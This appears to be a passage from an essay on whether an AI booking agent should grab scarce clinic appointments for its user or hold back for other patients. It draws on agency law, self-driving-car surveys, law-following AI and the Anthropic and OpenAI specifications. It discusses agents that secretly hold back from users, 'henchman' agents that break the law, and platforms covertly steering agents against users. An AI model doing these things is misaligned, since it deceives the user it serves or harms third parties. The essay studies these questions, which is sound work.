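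The duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, add that agents remain personally liable for unlawful acts their clients order. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law covers third parties who deal with an agent, as well as the agent and the client. For example, a seller who loses money because an agent exceeded its authority can sue the agent.

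These limits do little to help a patient who finds the calendar full. That patient has made no deal with the agent, and an agent that lawfully holds five appointments breaks none of these duties. Agency law supports the claim that an agent must not secretly trade away its user's interests, but it doesn't settle how much the agent may take from strangers.

The comparison with human agents is also imperfect. Riedl and Desai point out that software can't agree to serve someone or pay damages. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. For now, the more obvious conflict of interest is between the user and the company that builds or runs the agent.

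### The case for restraint

If every agent holds five appointments to do its best for its own user, every user ends up worse off. A developer whose agents all behave alike should therefore consider the combined effect of their choices. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly treats Claude's decisions about how to respond as more like "policies" than individual choices, because many people send Claude similar messages. Anthropic uses this reasoning mainly for requests that some people might misuse, but it also applies to agents that book appointments.

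As with large fleets of self-driving cars, restraint can benefit a developer's own users if there are enough of them. Suppose a developer's agents serve a share s of all patients. If they all hold five appointments, each of the developer's users gains £30 but loses £80 × s because of the developer's other agents. Restraint therefore makes these users better off as a group if the developer serves more than 37.5% of patients (80 × s > 30), although each user would still prefer an exception for themselves.

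A smaller developer can defend restraint only by arguing that saving other people £80 is worth a £30 loss to the user, and the user may disagree.

The agent also has to guess how much harm it does. If the clinic has plenty of free appointments, holding five of them harms nobody, and holding back only makes the user worse off. If the clinic is full, the agent still doesn't know how ill the other patients are, or whether anyone could use an appointment released the evening before. A developer that tells its agents to hold back makes this judgement for millions of people who did not choose it.

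### The car people want others to buy

People may approve of restraint but not want it from their own machines. In six online surveys, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked 1,928 Americans about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passengers or kill pedestrians. Their paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, later appeared in *Science*.

In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian. Participants in a third survey imagined riding with another person, such as a family member. Their median rating of how likely they would be to buy a car was 50 out of 100 for one that always protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths.

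In a fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for a car they would buy themselves.

A law could require every car to minimise deaths, but participants generally opposed one. Their median rating of how likely they were to buy a self-driving car was 21 under such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but could increase deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, self-driving cars that protect their passengers would kill 100, and cars that minimise deaths would kill 95. If the law delayed the switch by a year, 900 more people would die that year. The law would then save 5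 people a year, so it would take 180 years to make up for the delay.

*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the same data more hopefully, because participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, and most cars carry only one person. The paper reinterprets the earlier answers without replicating the study. It also overlooks that people who usually drive alone may choose a car with their children in mind.

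The surveys are good evidence that people can want other people's machines to behave differently from their own. They are weaker evidence about what people would buy, because participants were imagining rare emergencies in cars they couldn't yet own. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes may change. A limit on appointments is a much smaller sacrifice for a user than the risk of being killed by their car, so it would probably put off fewer buyers.

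### The case for a division of labour

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal "but only within the bounds of the law". They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the person they work for. Suppose the law limits each patient to one appointment, and one offender in ten is caught and fined £100. A henchman would hold five appointments, because the £30 benefit exceeds the expected fine of £10, while a law-following agent would hold one even if nobody were checking.

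Under this arrangement, the agent does not have to weigh its user's needs against those of strangers it knows nothing about. Users know in advance what the agent will refuse to do, and a public body that sets the rules is accountable for them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with law is more legitimate than aligning it with values. Rules can also leave room for unusual needs. If the clinic charged £20 for each late release, a loyal agent would hold five appointments and release four of them late only if the flexibility was worth more than £80 to the patient, although such a fee would be hardest on poorer patients.

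The weakness is that someone has to write good rules in time. In Britain, resellers traded driving test bookings for years before the government banned booking on a learner's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues also make their case mainly for high-stakes uses such as government, and for core areas such as constitutional and criminal law. Applying the idea to a clinic's booking terms goes well beyond that case.

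Rules also depend on agents disclosing whom they serve. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables and resell them, which raises the price for diners and leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody comes. They want developers to train agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they represent. A restaurant could then accept a regular customer's agent and turn away a reseller's. A clinic that limits appointments per person needs the same information.

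### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published Claude's constitution for Anthropic on January 21. The version online in June 2026 distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others whose interests it should still consider. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but "without representing their interests".

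Anthropic says Claude should do what is "most beneficial" when a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties or society. It compares Claude to a contractor who follows clients' wishes but keeps to the "safety codes that protect others". This guidance combines two of the answers. Doing what is most beneficial could require restraint whenever others lose more than the user gains, while a contractor who obeys safety codes can otherwise do what the client wants.

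Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it follows a request, so Claude would need a better reason to hold the five appointments if the user hadn't asked for them. Anthropic also wants Claude to be open about any part of a task it declines to do, which rules out secretly holding back. Anthropic says unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe", and acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

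OpenAI (2025) covers harm to other people in the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. One example is an assistant that shares "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person". The remedies include "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds". In a March 2026 post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". It is unclear from these passages whether making strangers wait longer counts as a side effect.

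The post also commits OpenAI to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. However, Riedl and Desai point to a threat to loyalty in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, whose "chain of command" puts platform and developer instructions above the user's. A shopping platform could therefore secretly tell its agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more.

### Five appointments

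| | The user has said nothing | The user knowingly asks for five | The clinic allows one per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Five, if the user would want this | Five | One, unless the user gains by breaking the rule |
| Restraint | One, and the agent tells the user | Usually one, with an explanation | One |
| Division of labour | Five, if the user would want this | Five | One |

Even a loyal agent shouldn't assume that its user wants it to hold five appointments. Under the American Law Institute's rules, agents have authority to do what they reasonably believe the client wants, and some patients would be embarrassed to learn that four appointments had gone to waste for their convenience. The agent could ask, and if the user agrees to hold only one, all three answers allow it, which resolves the conflict.

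If the user knowingly asks for five, supporters of loyalty think the agent should comply. Supporters of restraint object that the user can give up their own £30 but has no right to give up the other patients' £80. Under a division of labour, the user's consent matters only where no rule applies, because a user can't waive a rule that protects someone else.

The answers also differ on who should set the limit on what an agent may do for its user. Under loyalty the user decides, under restraint the developer does, and under a division of labour the clinic or the government does. Each of these parties has a bias. The user doesn't bear the harm, the developer wants to keep its customers, and a clinic that charges for late releases may prefer the fees to filled appointments.

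Restraint is hardest to defend when other agents take all they can. The argument that greed hurts the agent's own user no longer applies, because the user loses £80 by holding one appointment and only £50 by holding five. The moral argument still applies, because holding back saves other patients £80, but users may switch to a greedier agent. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, selfish agents spread through large groups in this way. A rule that binds every agent avoids the problem. Without one, an agent could choose to hold back only while others do, but an ordinary booking page doesn't show how many appointments other patients hold.
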